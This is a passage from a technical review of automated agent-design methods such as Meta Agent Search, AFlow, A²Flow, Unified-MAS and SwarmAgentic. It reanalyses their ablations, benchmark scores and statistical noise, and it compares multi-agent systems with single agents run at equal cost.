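Few groups have tested a human input by removing or replacing it and rerunning the same search. The results so far depend on the task. Seed agents may have helped Meta Agent Search on a reading test but seem to have hurt it on school maths. AFlow did almost as well without its operators on the only benchmark where its developers report removing them, but operators built from outside knowledge helped it a lot in law, medicine, finance and travel planning.

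### Meta Agent Search without seeds

Hu and colleagues reran their search on four benchmarks without the seven seed agents. The meta agent still received the framework code, and the archive still filled up with its own designs as the search went on. The margins are 95 percent intervals:

| Benchmark | Best seed agent | Search from an empty archive | Search from seven seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
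| MGSM (%) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 67.5 ± 3.3 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The seeds raised the DROP score by 5.5 points and lowered the MGSM score by 14.1. The differences on MMLU and GPQA are well within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues conclude that good initial solutions generally help, with maths as the exception, but only the DROP result supports the general rule. The average score over the four benchmarks is slightly higher without seeds, at 60.7 against 59.3. Each score comes from a single search, and the margins of error do not include variation between searches.

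El and colleagues ran the seeded search three times with the same two models, which gives a rough idea of how large that luck can be. Their best seed agents scored 64.8 on DROP and 38.4 on MGSM, within a point or so of the original figures. The agents their searches found scored 71.9 and 41.2, compared with 79.4 and 53.4 for Hu and colleagues. Repeating the seeded search changed the MGSM score by 12 points, almost as much as removing the seeds did.

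El and colleagues also report that scores on these two benchmarks varied by 2 to 8 points between their three runs, depending on the version of the search. If one search typically varies by about 5 points, the gap between two single searches varies by about 7, so the 5.5-point gain on DROP could easily be luck. The 14-point loss on MGSM is about twice that variation, so it is probably real, but the comparison needs repeating. This estimate of the variation is a little high because some of the spread comes from El and colleagues' smaller test sets of 200 questions.

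Hu and colleagues suggest that the MGSM search did better without seeds because the meta agent had no ready-made patterns to follow, so it tried a wider range of reasoning strategies in its thirty attempts, and variety helps in maths. This is plausible, but they did not measure how varied the designs were in either search.

A more mundane explanation is that the seeds contained a fault. They scored between 23.8 and 39.0 percent on MGSM, which is very low for school maths. Ebrahimi and colleagues later found, with a different executor, that the same hand-written agents returned MGSM answers in the wrong data type. A meta agent given seven programs that share a fault, with only a single score for each, may well copy the fault along with the design. A meta agent with an empty archive has to write its own code for returning answers and could use the right data type by chance. Rerunning both searches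 with the data type corrected in the seeds would show which explanation is better.

### AFlow without operators

In a test on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues removed all of AFlow's operators except Custom, a plain model call. AFlow scored 93.1 percent without them and 93.5 percent with them.

This benchmark can't show much about whether operators help, because a direct call to GPT-4o mini already scores 92.7 and the full method scores only 0.8 points higher. Removing one part of the method is therefore unlikely to lower the score by more than 0.8 points. If the test set is four fifths of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's standard test split, the gap between the two searches is about four problems, and the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points. The experiment can't reliably distinguish operators that contribute nothing from operators that supply the whole gain.

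Zhang and colleagues chose GSM8K because it is their largest dataset, which reduces chance variation. That is reasonable, but MATH would have been more informative because AFlow beat a direct call by 7.6 points on it, over three times the standard error for its roughly 490 test problems. On MBPP, the gap was 11.6 points.

Operators probably matter more on MATH and MBPP for another reason, which is that Programmer and Test run code, while Custom only calls the model. School maths rarely needs code execution. Removing the operators on MATH and MBPP would take away code execution as well as some ready-made patterns, and code execution is much harder to replace with a well-worded prompt.

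The search without operators produced a workflow that solves the problem in three ways, once with algebra, once with a diagram or some other method, and once by estimating and then refining. A fourth call compares the three solutions and picks one. The meta agent's prompt had recommended this ensemble.

This workflow is arguably better built than the one AFlow found with operators, because it varies its prompts and needs four calls, whereas the other repeats a single prompt and needs seven to nine. In this case, the ready-made Ensemble operator may have made the meta agent less likely to look for ways to produce different answers. This is only one example, however, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether this workflow is the one that scored 93.1.

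### Operators that a model extracts from examples

AFlow's users have to supply operators for each new kind of task. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A²Flow*, object that this makes AFlow hard to use on household chores or games, and that nobody has shown its operators to be near the best. Their method has a model derive the operators from solved examples before the search starts:

1. The model reads each validation example with its expert solution, and writes a small workflow for it as code. Every step in that workflow becomes a candidate operator.
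2. The model groups candidates that do similar work and merges them.
3. The model merges them further, in six independent attempts of three rounds each, and then combines the six results into one short list.

A Python interpreter checks the code at each step, and the model rewrites anything that fails. On MATH, the list shrank like this:

| Stage | Operators |
|---|---|
| After step 1 | CoprimeGenerator, MoneyRoundingOperator, ParseStemLeafPlot, FractionConversionOperator and many more |
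| After step 2 | ProblemAnalyzer, DataProcessor, MathematicalSolver, LogicalReasoner, SolutionValidator, OutputFormatter |
| After step 3 | Analyzer, Processor, Validator |

Merging removed nearly everything specific to mathematics. Each final operator is a single model call with a general instruction. Processor's prompt is "Process, transform and compute solutions through extraction, structuring and logical reasoning." The meta agent could write a better instruction with Custom. The prompts for all three steps also partly determine the outcome, because they name "execution, validation" as examples of what to extract. Six of the eight benchmarks ended up with an operator whose name contains some form of validate, check or verify.

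The search then runs as in AFlow, except that each operator receives the outputs of all earlier operators in the workflow. Zhao and colleagues call this operator memory. AFlow's operators normally see only what the code passes to them.

With GPT-4o mini as executor, Zhao and colleagues' method averaged 81.5 on AFlow's six benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for AFlow. Their AFlow scores match those that Zhang and colleagues published, except on HumanEval, where their table lists 90.9 instead of 94.7. With the original figure, their average lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.2, and AFlow scores higher on HumanEval. Zhao and colleagues also write that HumanEval is the only benchmark where their method does not come first, which fits the original figure better than the one in their table.

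An ablation on MATH separates the generated operators from the memory:

| Version | MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| AFlow's hand-written operators, no memory | 56.2 |
| Generated operators, no memory | 53.9 |
| Generated operators with memory | 58.5 |

The generated operators alone did slightly worse than the hand-written ones, and the gain appeared only when the memory was added. Zhao and colleagues still credit the operators with the larger share of the gain, but they did not test hand-written operators with memory, which would have settled the question. The gaps are about 11 problems each, close to the standard error, so the safest reading is that the two kinds of operator are about equally good on MATH. That would still be useful, because nobody had to write the generated operators, although people do have to supply expert solutions as examples.

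Their clearest gain is on DROP, where they also ran AFlow themselves. With GPT-4o mini, their best workflow scored 85.8 for $0.51, and AFlow's best scored 82.0 for $1.37. With stronger executors, the lead fell to 1.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3, though the new workflow still cost less than half as much. Some of this saving was also available with AFlow, whose second-best workflow with GPT-4o mini scored 81.5 for $0.42.

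Household tasks and games test the argument better because the hand-written operators were not designed for them. With DeepSeek-V3 as executor, the method averaged 38.4 percent across the two ALFWorld test sets and TextCraft, compared with 32.2 percent for AFlow and 25.9 percent for a plain ReAct agent.

A building block can also waste attempts, as the log of the ALFWorld search shows. The search began with a single Executor, which solved 7 of the 33 validation tasks. Adding Planner raised this to 10, and letting the plan change after feedback raised it to 11. The meta agent added Validator in four of the nine later rounds. It helped once, by one task, when the workflow was still only an Executor. The other three times, the number of solved tasks fell from 10 or 11 to 4 or 5. Zhao and colleagues explain that the validator relied on the model's own judgement and not on what happened in the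 simulated house. A person might have dropped Validator after the second failure, but it stayed on the list of operators, and the meta agent kept adding it in new places.

### Operators written from outside knowledge

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Unified-MAS*, take the opposite approach and make the operators more specialised. They argue that general operators such as chain of thought and debate lack the expertise that legal or medical work needs. A meta agent that invents specialist operators during the search is limited to what it learned in training, and it has to design the operators and their arrangement at the same time. Unified-MAS therefore writes the operators first, then passes them to an existing method such as AFlow or ScoreFlow.

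A model first reads some validation examples and lists keywords, such as the field, the constraints and the knowledge that experts take for granted. It uses these to search Google, GitHub and Google Scholar for background, system designs, code and evaluation methods. It then writes a set of operators based on summaries of the results. For court cases, one set became a workflow that structures the case, finds the relevant law, checks the facts, calculates damages and drafts the judgment.

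The system then looks for the weakest operator. It runs the operators in order and measures how likely a second model is to produce the right answer after reading the outputs so far:

J(t) = average log-probability of the right answer's tokens, given the question and outputs 1 to t

improvement(t) = tanh( (J(t) − J(0)) / |J(0)| + 1 )

S(t) = 0.4 × improvement(t) + 0.6 × consistency(t)

reward(t) = S(t) − S(t − 1)

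J(0) is the value of J given only the question. Consistency is Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how steadily J has risen from one output to the next.

Suppose J(0) is −2, and J is −1.6, −1.2 and −1.4 after three operators. After the second operator, J has risen at every step, so consistency is 1, improvement is 0.89 and S is 0.95. The third operator makes the right answer less likely. Improvement falls only to 0.86, but consistency falls to 0.33, so S drops to 0.54 and the third operator's reward is −0.41. Most of this penalty comes from breaking the upward trend, and little from the size of the setback. The system averages each operator's rewards over the validation examples, rewrites the operator with the lowest average and repeats this ten times.

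Lin and colleagues tested the operators on TravelPlanner and three other specialised benchmarks. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, J1Bench asks for a verdict in a court case, and DeepFund asks whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. A language model grades HealthBench and J1Bench. These are the scores with GPT-5 mini running every part of the system, plus AIME for comparison:

| Benchmark | Direct call | AFlow, general operators | AFlow, researched operators | Hand-designed specialist system |
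|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 3.9 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| HealthBench | 37.8 | 40.2 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| J1Bench | 23.8 | 24.2 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| DeepFund | 12.2 | 14.0 | 39.0 | 34.6 |
| Average of the four | 19.4 | 20.8 | 36.3 | 33.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 67.4 | – |

The rise from 20.84 to 36.30 is an average over the four specialised benchmarks. AFlow with general operators was barely better than a direct call and cost 16 times as much to run. With the researched operators, it beat the average of four systems hand-designed for these tasks, and this held for all four models that Lin and colleagues tried. However, the hand-designed system scored higher on TravelPlanner with GPT-5 mini.

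The largest gain, on DeepFund, took AFlow from much worse than chance with general operators to roughly chance with the new ones, given a test of 107 cases. Picking buy, sell or hold at random would be right a third of the time. The new operators may have corrected a bias towards one answer more than they added financial skill. With Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as executors, though, AFlow with the new operators scored over 54 percent, which is clearly better than chance.

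AFlow with GPT-5 mini gained 8.2 points on AIME, or four problems out of 49, compared with 15.5 points on the specialised tasks. Lin and colleagues also gave the operators to ScoreFlow, MAS² and MAS-Zero, which designs a system for each question without a validation set. Averaged over all four methods, the gain with GPT-5 mini was 10.6 points on the specialised tasks and 4.6 on AIME. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains were almost equal, at 10.1 and 9.5 points. It is therefore plausible that domain operators help most in specialised fields, but this depends on the model, and the AIME test is small.

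When GPT-5 mini wrote its own operators, AFlow averaged 35.8, almost the same as with operators written by Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model. This is evidence that the operators don't simply pass on Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge.

The web search may matter more, though the evidence is thin. In a test on DeepFund using MAS² with DeepSeek-V3.2, the full method scored 29.0 percent, compared with 24.3 percent without web search, a difference of five cases. The original MAS², with its general operators, scored 27.1 percent. Specialist operators written from the model's own memory may therefore be no better than general ones, as one would expect from Lin and colleagues' argument.

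These gains are partly due to the short searches, since good operators help most when there is little time to discover anything else. To save money, Lin and colleagues cut AFlow from 20 rounds to 10 and ran each design on the validation set once instead of the original five times. The operators were also cheap, at $9 to $15 per benchmark to write and refine a set.

### What a search learns from its own designs

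The material that a meta agent reads also includes its own earlier attempts. The advantage that El and colleagues found in hiding those attempts varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best seed, no search | Full archive shown | Only the seven seeds shown | Seven best designs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
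| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

MGSM accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the full archive and the seeds alone. On the other three benchmarks, the two differ by less than 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The evidence that a long archive hurts therefore comes mostly from MGSM, which is also the benchmark on which Hu and colleagues did better without seeds.

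El and colleagues report that showing the best designs, which they call the evolutionary approach, improves on showing the seeds alone. The improvement appears only on the questions that guided the search, where the best agent averaged 60.3 with the best designs and 60.0 with the seeds.

The long archive also made ordinary designs worse. The fifteen best agents from each MGSM search averaged 22.4 percent on the search questions when the meta agent saw the full archive, and 39.8 percent when it saw only the seeds. Results varied widely between runs, which suggests that many designs in some runs failed outright. Using the full archive also costs more, because the price of each new design rises steadily as the archive grows.

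This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' empty-archive run, which also showed the meta agent every design it had written so far, yet produced the best MGSM agent in either study. If a long archive were the main problem, that run should have suffered too. Perhaps the archive's contents matter more than its length, and the weak seeds hurt the search. Generating thirty independent proposals with no seeds would separate the two explanations. El and colleagues did not run that experiment, as all three of their versions began with the same seven agents.

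What the meta agent saw also affected how much the designs overlapped in the questions they got right. Agents descended from the best designs overlapped most, those written from the seeds alone overlapped slightly less, and those written with the full archive in view overlapped least. Weaker agents tend to overlap less on this measure, so the variety in the last group may partly reflect poor performance. A second measure, which also counts shared failures as matches, showed similar trends.

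Their other test counted the questions that at least one of the 90 designs from three searches got right. The share averaged 94 to 96 percent, depending on the version. On MGSM it was 89 to 95 percent, although the best single agent solved only 41 to 57 percent of the same questions. In principle, then, a good way of choosing between agents could gain far more than another thirty rounds of search. But the choice has to be made without knowing the right answer, and if only one agent in 90 got a question right, that may have been a lucky guess.

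GPQA questions are multiple choice, so if 90 agents guessed at random, at least one would almost certainly answer each question correctly. Yet all 90 agents failed on between 5 and 8 percent of attempts. They must have been making the same mistakes, presumably because they all use GPT-3.5, which gets the same facts wrong however its calls are arranged. Rearranging calls to one model therefore produces less variety than the agents' different names and structures suggest. The searches are also expensive, and El and colleagues calculate that only those on DROP and MMLU could ever repay their cost.

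### When starting material saves effort

Starting material helps most when it contains something the meta agent could not easily write itself, such as a tool that runs code or facts from a specialist field. It helps much less when it only describes a pattern the meta agent knows from training, such as an ensemble. This would explain why AFlow lost so little on school maths when it had no operators, and why it gained so much on court cases from researched operators.

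Seed agents and operators can hinder the search when they are weak for the task or the executor. The maths seeds are probably one example, and the ALFWorld validator is another. EvoMAS also gained from hand-written starting designs, but lost part of that gain when the pool grew to include a 14-agent hierarchy.

Before a search begins, researchers can run each seed agent on the validation questions and read a few of its wrong answers. A seed that scores no better than a direct call to the model, or fails because of its output format, should be repaired or left out. Checking seven seeds takes seven runs of the validation set, while a thirty-round search needs at least thirty.

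A search may also not need to choose in advance between starting with seeds and starting without them. Since separate proposals did as well as ones that built on one another, a search could write fifteen designs with the seeds in view and fifteen without, at no extra cost, and use validation scores to choose between them. With 128 validation questions, this would reliably detect a difference as large as the one on MGSM. It would not detect differences of 1 or 2 points, but those hardly matter.

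## How much of the reported gap do templates explain?

Experiments that add or remove starting material within a single search have had mixed results. The best-known evidence for starting from scratch instead compares two different searches. In *SwarmAgentic*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report a relative improvement of 261.8 percent on TravelPlanner over Meta Agent Search, which they call ADAS. They credit this to full automation on a task where no template fits. The gap is real, but the two searches differed in so many ways that this comparison can't show how much of it comes from templates.

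### From 16 queries to 58

With GPT-4o as executor, SwarmAgentic's team solved 58 of the 180 test queries (32.2 percent) and Meta Agent Search's best agent solved 16 (8.9 percent). The difference is 23 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 15 to 31, so luck in the choice of test queries can't explain it. The relative gain is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 120 to 500 percent.

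With GPT-3.5 the scores were 3.3 and 1.1 percent, or six queries against two. That is a relative gain of 200 percent, but if the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28 percent of the time.

TravelPlanner's scoring also widens the gap, because one broken constraint fails the whole plan. With GPT-4o, the scores in percent were:

| Measure | Meta Agent Search | SwarmAgentic |
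|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints met | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Plans that meet every commonsense constraint | 34.4 | 56.1 |
| Hard constraints met, such as the budget | 50.2 | 66.7 |
| Plans that meet every hard constraint | 27.8 | 52.8 |
| Plans that meet everything | 8.9 | 32.2 |

Small improvements on each constraint can produce a much larger improvement in the final pass rate. If a plan had to satisfy eight independent constraints, a system that met each one 88.5 percent of the time would pass 38 percent of the time, and one that met each 92.9 percent of the time would pass 55 percent of the time. The final pass rate is still the right measure for a traveller, who can't use a plan that breaks the budget. But a relative gain of 262 percent doesn't mean that the team is 3.6 times better at each part of planning.

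### The other five tasks

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested creative writing, MGSM and three scheduling tasks from the Natural Plan benchmark. Each cell gives the score with GPT-3.5, then with GPT-4o. SPP is a fixed prompt that makes one model play several personas. Creative writing is scored from 1 to 10, and the other scores are percentages.

| Task | Direct call | Chain of thought | SPP | EvoAgent | Meta Agent Search | SwarmAgentic |
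|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 0.0 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 1.1 / 7.2 | 1.1 / 8.9 | 3.3 / 32.2 |
| Trip planning | 7.3 / 3.7 | 9.0 / 1.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.6 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 3.1 | 13.1 / 13.1 |
| Meeting planning | 19.0 / 45.0 | 19.0 / 50.0 | 4.0 / 33.0 | 4.0 / 38.0 | 11.0 / 43.0 | 23.0 / 56.0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 19.9 / 43.0 | 20.0 / 60.0 | 22.0 / 44.0 | 21.6 / 52.0 | 21.0 / 66.0 | 28.0 / 82.0 |
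| Creative writing | 5.0 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 7.0 | 5.9 / 7.6 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 6.2 / 7.3 | 8.2 / 8.5 |
| MGSM | 28.1 / 87.3 | 28.7 / 81.0 | 55.2 / 84.9 | 57.3 / 87.0 | 29.0 / 87.0 | 65.6 / 88.4 |

SwarmAgentic has the best score on every task with both executors, but its lead varies a lot. On calendar scheduling with GPT-4o, it beats Meta Agent Search by 16 points. Most scores on that task are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, where the difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. On meeting planning, it beats plain chain of thought by 6 points, which is well within the error for a test of that size. Its trip planning score is consistent with 21 correct answers out of 160, and Meta Agent Search's score with five. The direct call and chain of thought scores on trip planning don't fit 160 questions, so those two baselines may have used a different sample.

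On MGSM with GPT-4o, the lead over Meta Agent Search is 1.4 points, or 11 questions out of 800, which is less than one standard error. A direct call also scores slightly higher than Meta Agent Search. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reasonably conclude that full automation doesn't hurt performance on a task that suits templates, but the result doesn't show a benefit either.

The 36.6-point lead on MGSM with GPT-3.5 is too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with templates. SPP is as rigid a template as any in the table, yet it scores 55.2, almost twice the score of a direct call, while step-by-step reasoning adds almost nothing to the direct call's score. This suggests that some methods lose points because of how they return their answers. SwarmAgentic's MGSM team may avoid this loss because it ends with a role whose only job is to format the result.

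The GPT-4o results offer some support for the claim that templates limit these systems. SPP meets none of Zhang, Lin and colleagues' three criteria for autonomy, EvoAgent meets one and Meta Agent Search meets two, and their scores rise in that order on all four planning tasks. But a direct call, with no search and no team, beats all three on trip and meeting planning. With GPT-3.5, that order does not hold for trip planning, calendar scheduling or MGSM. Across all six tasks and both executors, Meta Agent Search scores below a direct call in five of twelve comparisons. Its search space contains the direct call as a one-line program, so the low scores suggest a problem with how the search ran.

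### What else differed

| | SwarmAgentic | Meta Agent Search as a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | None | Seven seed agents, with the role-based ones adapted to each task |
| Designs scored | 55 | At most 30 new ones |
| Feedback | A score, a description of what went wrong and a model's diagnosis | One score per design |
| The meta agent writes | Roles and steps, then code based on a worked example | A whole Python program |
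| Each agent sees the task | Always | Only if the program passes it on |
| Meta agent | GPT-4o mini | Probably GPT-4o mini |

The number of designs each method scores probably affects the gap. In the creative-writing ablation, SwarmAgentic with five teams and five rounds scores 30 designs, which is Meta Agent Search's limit. This smaller search got 6.9, only 0.7 points above a direct call, while the full search got 8.8. In the main tests with GPT-4o, Meta Agent Search beat a direct call by 1.0 point. The comparison is rough because the ablation used 20 tasks and the main test used 95, but it provides no evidence that SwarmAgentic does better when both searches score 30 designs.

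Feedback probably matters more. In SwarmAgentic's released code, the user writes a scoring function that returns both a score and a description of the problem. The "objective function" in the paper's claim therefore also provides written criticism, while Meta Agent Search receives only a score.

This difference is especially important on TravelPlanner, where the search used nine training queries. A design that solves 8.9 percent of queries on average has a 43 percent chance of solving none of the nine, which would give it the same score as a design that can never solve any. If Meta Agent Search trained on the same nine queries, as the paper implies, its meta agent was probably given many designs that scored zero and had little basis for choosing among them. A written note that the hotel breaks the minimum-stay rule is useful even when the score is zero. Feedback beyond the score can have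 a large effect. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, adding samples of right and wrong runs to an otherwise unchanged search raised its MGSM score by 35 points.

The released TravelPlanner command runs five rounds and reads a file named `train_45`, whereas the paper describes ten rounds and nine queries. The paper's training success rates of 11, 22 and 33 percent are rounded multiples of one ninth, which fits nine queries better. The repository lists no folder for the Meta Agent Search baseline, so readers can't check how that search ran.

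The paper also doesn't name the baseline's meta agent outright, but the caption of a table that includes Meta Agent Search describes the systems as discovered by GPT-4o mini. Hu and colleagues had used GPT-4o. Using the same meta agent for both methods is fair in one sense, but it may hurt Meta Agent Search more, because writing a complete program is harder than listing roles and steps.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not run AFlow, and they did not run Meta Agent Search from an empty archive, although its developers had already done so on other tasks. They chose baselines that rely on few task-specific assumptions, which excludes the methods that depend most on templates. That makes sense for comparing autonomous systems, but it leaves the effect of operators untested.

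### The program that lost

The printed Meta Agent Search design for TravelPlanner has an itinerary planner, a budget manager, a dining adviser and an activity coordinator. Each makes a proposal, the proposals go through a negotiation, and a fifth agent writes the plan. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of an accommodation agent. But the budget manager's instructions ask it to suggest accommodations within the budget, so the design does assign that task to an agent, though not to a dedicated one.

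The code has a more serious problem in its last step:

```python
meta_agent(proposals, meta_instruction)             # as printed
meta_agent([taskInfo] + proposals, meta_instruction)  # with the query
```

The agent that writes the final plan never receives the traveller's request, so it gets the dates, budget and preferences only if the proposals happen to repeat them. The negotiation makes 12 calls, three for each proposal, but each call starts from the original proposal and overwrites the previous call's result, so eight of the 12 have no effect on the plan. The itinerary planner also makes all 12 calls, so the dining and budget proposals come back as itineraries.

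SwarmAgentic can't make the first mistake, because its fixed agent prompt always includes the task. Hand-written scaffolding therefore helped the system that supposedly did without templates. Running the corrected program on all 180 queries would show how much it helped, and would take about 3,000 calls (17 per query) and no new search. If the score rose from 8.9 to 20 percent, for example, a missing variable would explain almost half of the gap.

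In an appendix, Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to Meta Agent Search's growing archive and preference for novelty, which lead it to "enumerate limitless possibilities within the search space". This explanation doesn't involve seed agents, and it's hard to reconcile with the claim that seeds confine the search, since it describes a search with too much freedom. El and colleagues' finding that a long archive can hurt gives the explanation some support.

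### One method, very different scores

Meta Agent Search's reported results vary widely between papers. On MGSM with GPT-3.5, it scored 53.4 percent in Hu and colleagues' paper, 41.2 on average in El and colleagues' three repeats, and 29.0 in the *SwarmAgentic* tests. Hu and colleagues' test and the *SwarmAgentic* test used the same version of GPT-3.5 and 800 questions each, and chain of thought scored nearly the same in both, 28.0 and 28.7. The executor and the questions therefore seem comparable, so the 24-point difference probably arose during the search.

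One possible cause is the model that ran the agents during the search. Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5. SwarmAgentic's released search code has a single model setting, with GPT-4o mini as the default, so the same model seems to have designed the teams and run them. If the baseline search worked the same way, it optimised designs for GPT-4o mini, which were then tested on MGSM with GPT-3.5. A stronger model may solve most school maths problems with any design, so the search would have little basis for choosing between designs.

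SwarmAgentic's lead over ADAS on MGSM with GPT-3.5 depends on which published ADAS score is used. SwarmAgentic scored 65.6 percent, more than double the 29.0 percent its paper reports for ADAS. But that is only 12 points above the score Hu and colleagues reported for ADAS with a seeded archive, and slightly below the 67.5 percent they got from an empty one, a difference within the margin of error. So when both searches start without seeds, the published scores show no advantage for SwarmAgentic, though it used a weaker meta agent.

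In the AFlow tests, Zhang and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search for 30 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as meta agent and GPT-4o mini as executor:

| Benchmark | Direct call | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 67.9 | 64.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 71.8 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.4 | 90.8 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 48.8 | 35.4 |
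| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 67.2 |

The search scored below chain of thought on all six benchmarks, although chain of thought is one of its usual seeds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the search being linear and keeping a simple record of past attempts. That could explain why it didn't improve on its seeds, but not why it did worse than them.

### How a search ends below its own seeds

If no new design beats the best seed on the validation set, Meta Agent Search can return that seed. A result well below the seeds therefore means something went wrong in the selection or the set-up.

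Small validation sets are one reason a search can return a design worse than its seed. Suppose the best seed would solve 39 percent of all MGSM questions, as debate did in Hu and colleagues' tests, and each of the 30 new designs would solve only 29 percent. On 128 validation questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the luckiest new design will score about 37 percent. If the errors are independent, it will beat the seed about a third of the time, and the search will then return a design that is 10 points worse. The real chance is lower because every design is tested on the same questions.

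Noise is a less convincing explanation for MBPP, where Meta Agent Search scored 18 points below chain of thought. Even with only 100 validation problems, there would be about a one in twenty chance that any of 30 designs that weak would beat the seed. The researchers may instead have picked the best new design even when a seed scored higher, in which case a poor search would always end below its seeds. Neither the AFlow paper nor the SwarmAgentic paper specifies whether a seed could be selected for this baseline.

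A weak meta agent writes worse designs, but it doesn't affect the quality of the seeds. A weak meta agent also doesn't explain the AFlow results, because the one AFlow used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was strong at programming for its time.

The framework's strict JSON replies may also cause some of the losses, since programs and mathematical notation are awkward to write in JSON. JSON reads `\b` as a backspace and `\f` as a form feed, so if a model writes the LaTeX commands `\boxed` or `\frac` without doubling the backslash, the parser silently damages them. The MATH scorer looks for the boxed answer. This explanation would fit the largest losses, which are on MBPP and MATH, but it's only a guess, and HumanEval, which also requires code, shows a smaller loss. Running the seven seeds unchanged inside the framework would show whether they reach the scores of the separate baselines.

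### An experiment that would isolate templates

The experiment needs one search algorithm in which only the starting material changes. Meta Agent Search is convenient because its seeds are already optional. Three versions would cover the main positions:

- *Empty:* the search gets the task description and the framework code.
- *General seeds:* it also gets the seven usual agents, after a check that each returns answers in the right format.
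- *Specialist template:* it gets a pipeline that people designed for the task, such as one that looks up prices, plans, checks the budget and repairs the plan.

Everything else should stay the same, including the meta agent, the executor, the number of designs scored, the validation queries and the written feedback. Seeds should count towards the number of designs and be eligible to win. Every agent should see the task by default, so that no version loses points because of a missing input. The validation set has to be much larger than nine queries, or the choice of winner will be mostly luck.

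The researchers should run all three versions on TravelPlanner and MGSM. If Zhang, Lin and colleagues are right, general seeds should hurt performance on travel planning but do little harm on maths. Contrary to this prediction, the only large published loss from seeds so far is on maths, in Hu and colleagues' empty-archive test. A specialist template may also beat the other two versions on travel planning, because fixed pipelines such as TriFlow do well there.

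One search per version isn't enough to compare versions reliably. Suppose repeated searches vary by about 5 points, in line with El and colleagues' results, and each test on 180 queries adds an error of about 3.4 points. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80 percent probability would then take about six searches per version. Three versions on TravelPlanner would need 18 searches, or roughly $5,400 at the $300 Hu and colleagues paid for a typical search. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 23 searches per version.

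Running each version with scores alone and with written feedback would double the number of runs, but it would measure how much written feedback, the other main candidate explanation, contributes to the gap. If written feedback helps the empty version much more than the seeded ones, part of the apparent advantage of starting from scratch comes from being told what went wrong.

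## Do generated systems beat a single agent at the same cost?

An experiment on templates would compare one search with another, but a user also needs to know whether the winning system beats a majority vote over a single model's answers at the same cost. This is often unclear from published comparisons. For example, the ARC agent from Meta Agent Search makes up to 41 calls per puzzle, but the majority-vote baseline used five answers.

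Besides crediting the reported gains to extra computing, sceptics have a theoretical argument that dividing a problem among agents can lose information.

### The argument from lost information

Suppose a planner reads ten documents and sends a summary to a second agent, which writes the answer. If the summary leaves out a date, the second agent can't recover it, whereas a single agent would still have it in its prompt. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this as an inequality:

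I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

When an agent writes a message based only on text that the single agent can also read, the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the text does. An ideal reader of the text therefore makes no more mistakes than an ideal reader of the message.

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five hand-designed teams the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent, debate 38.0 and a chain of agents working in sequence 37.6. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0 and the single agent 29.0, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because a model can barely reason in 100 tokens.

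Unlike ideal readers, real models overlook facts in long or noisy text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent in those cases. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, adds that a real model also gets better answers by doing more work on the same text. That work can be exchanging messages or voting, so the inequality can't settle which of the two is better.

### What an equal-cost comparison requires

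A debate costs more than its number of agents suggests, because each agent also reads the others' messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers use as many tokens as a debate with K agents and T rounds:

k = K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

Here r is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes. Five agents and three rounds give k = 15 + 40r. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 exam questions, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers and scored 56.7 percent. A vote over only 16 answers scored 58.1 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Debate also removed some of the variety that voting depends on, since all five debaters settled on the same wrong answer on 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate answers.

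If a multi-agent system beats a cheaper baseline, cooperation may not be the reason, since the baseline might have caught up with more samples. But if the cheaper baseline ties or wins, cooperation added nothing on that task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single call in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat a vote over several samples. Against votes or baselines with a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

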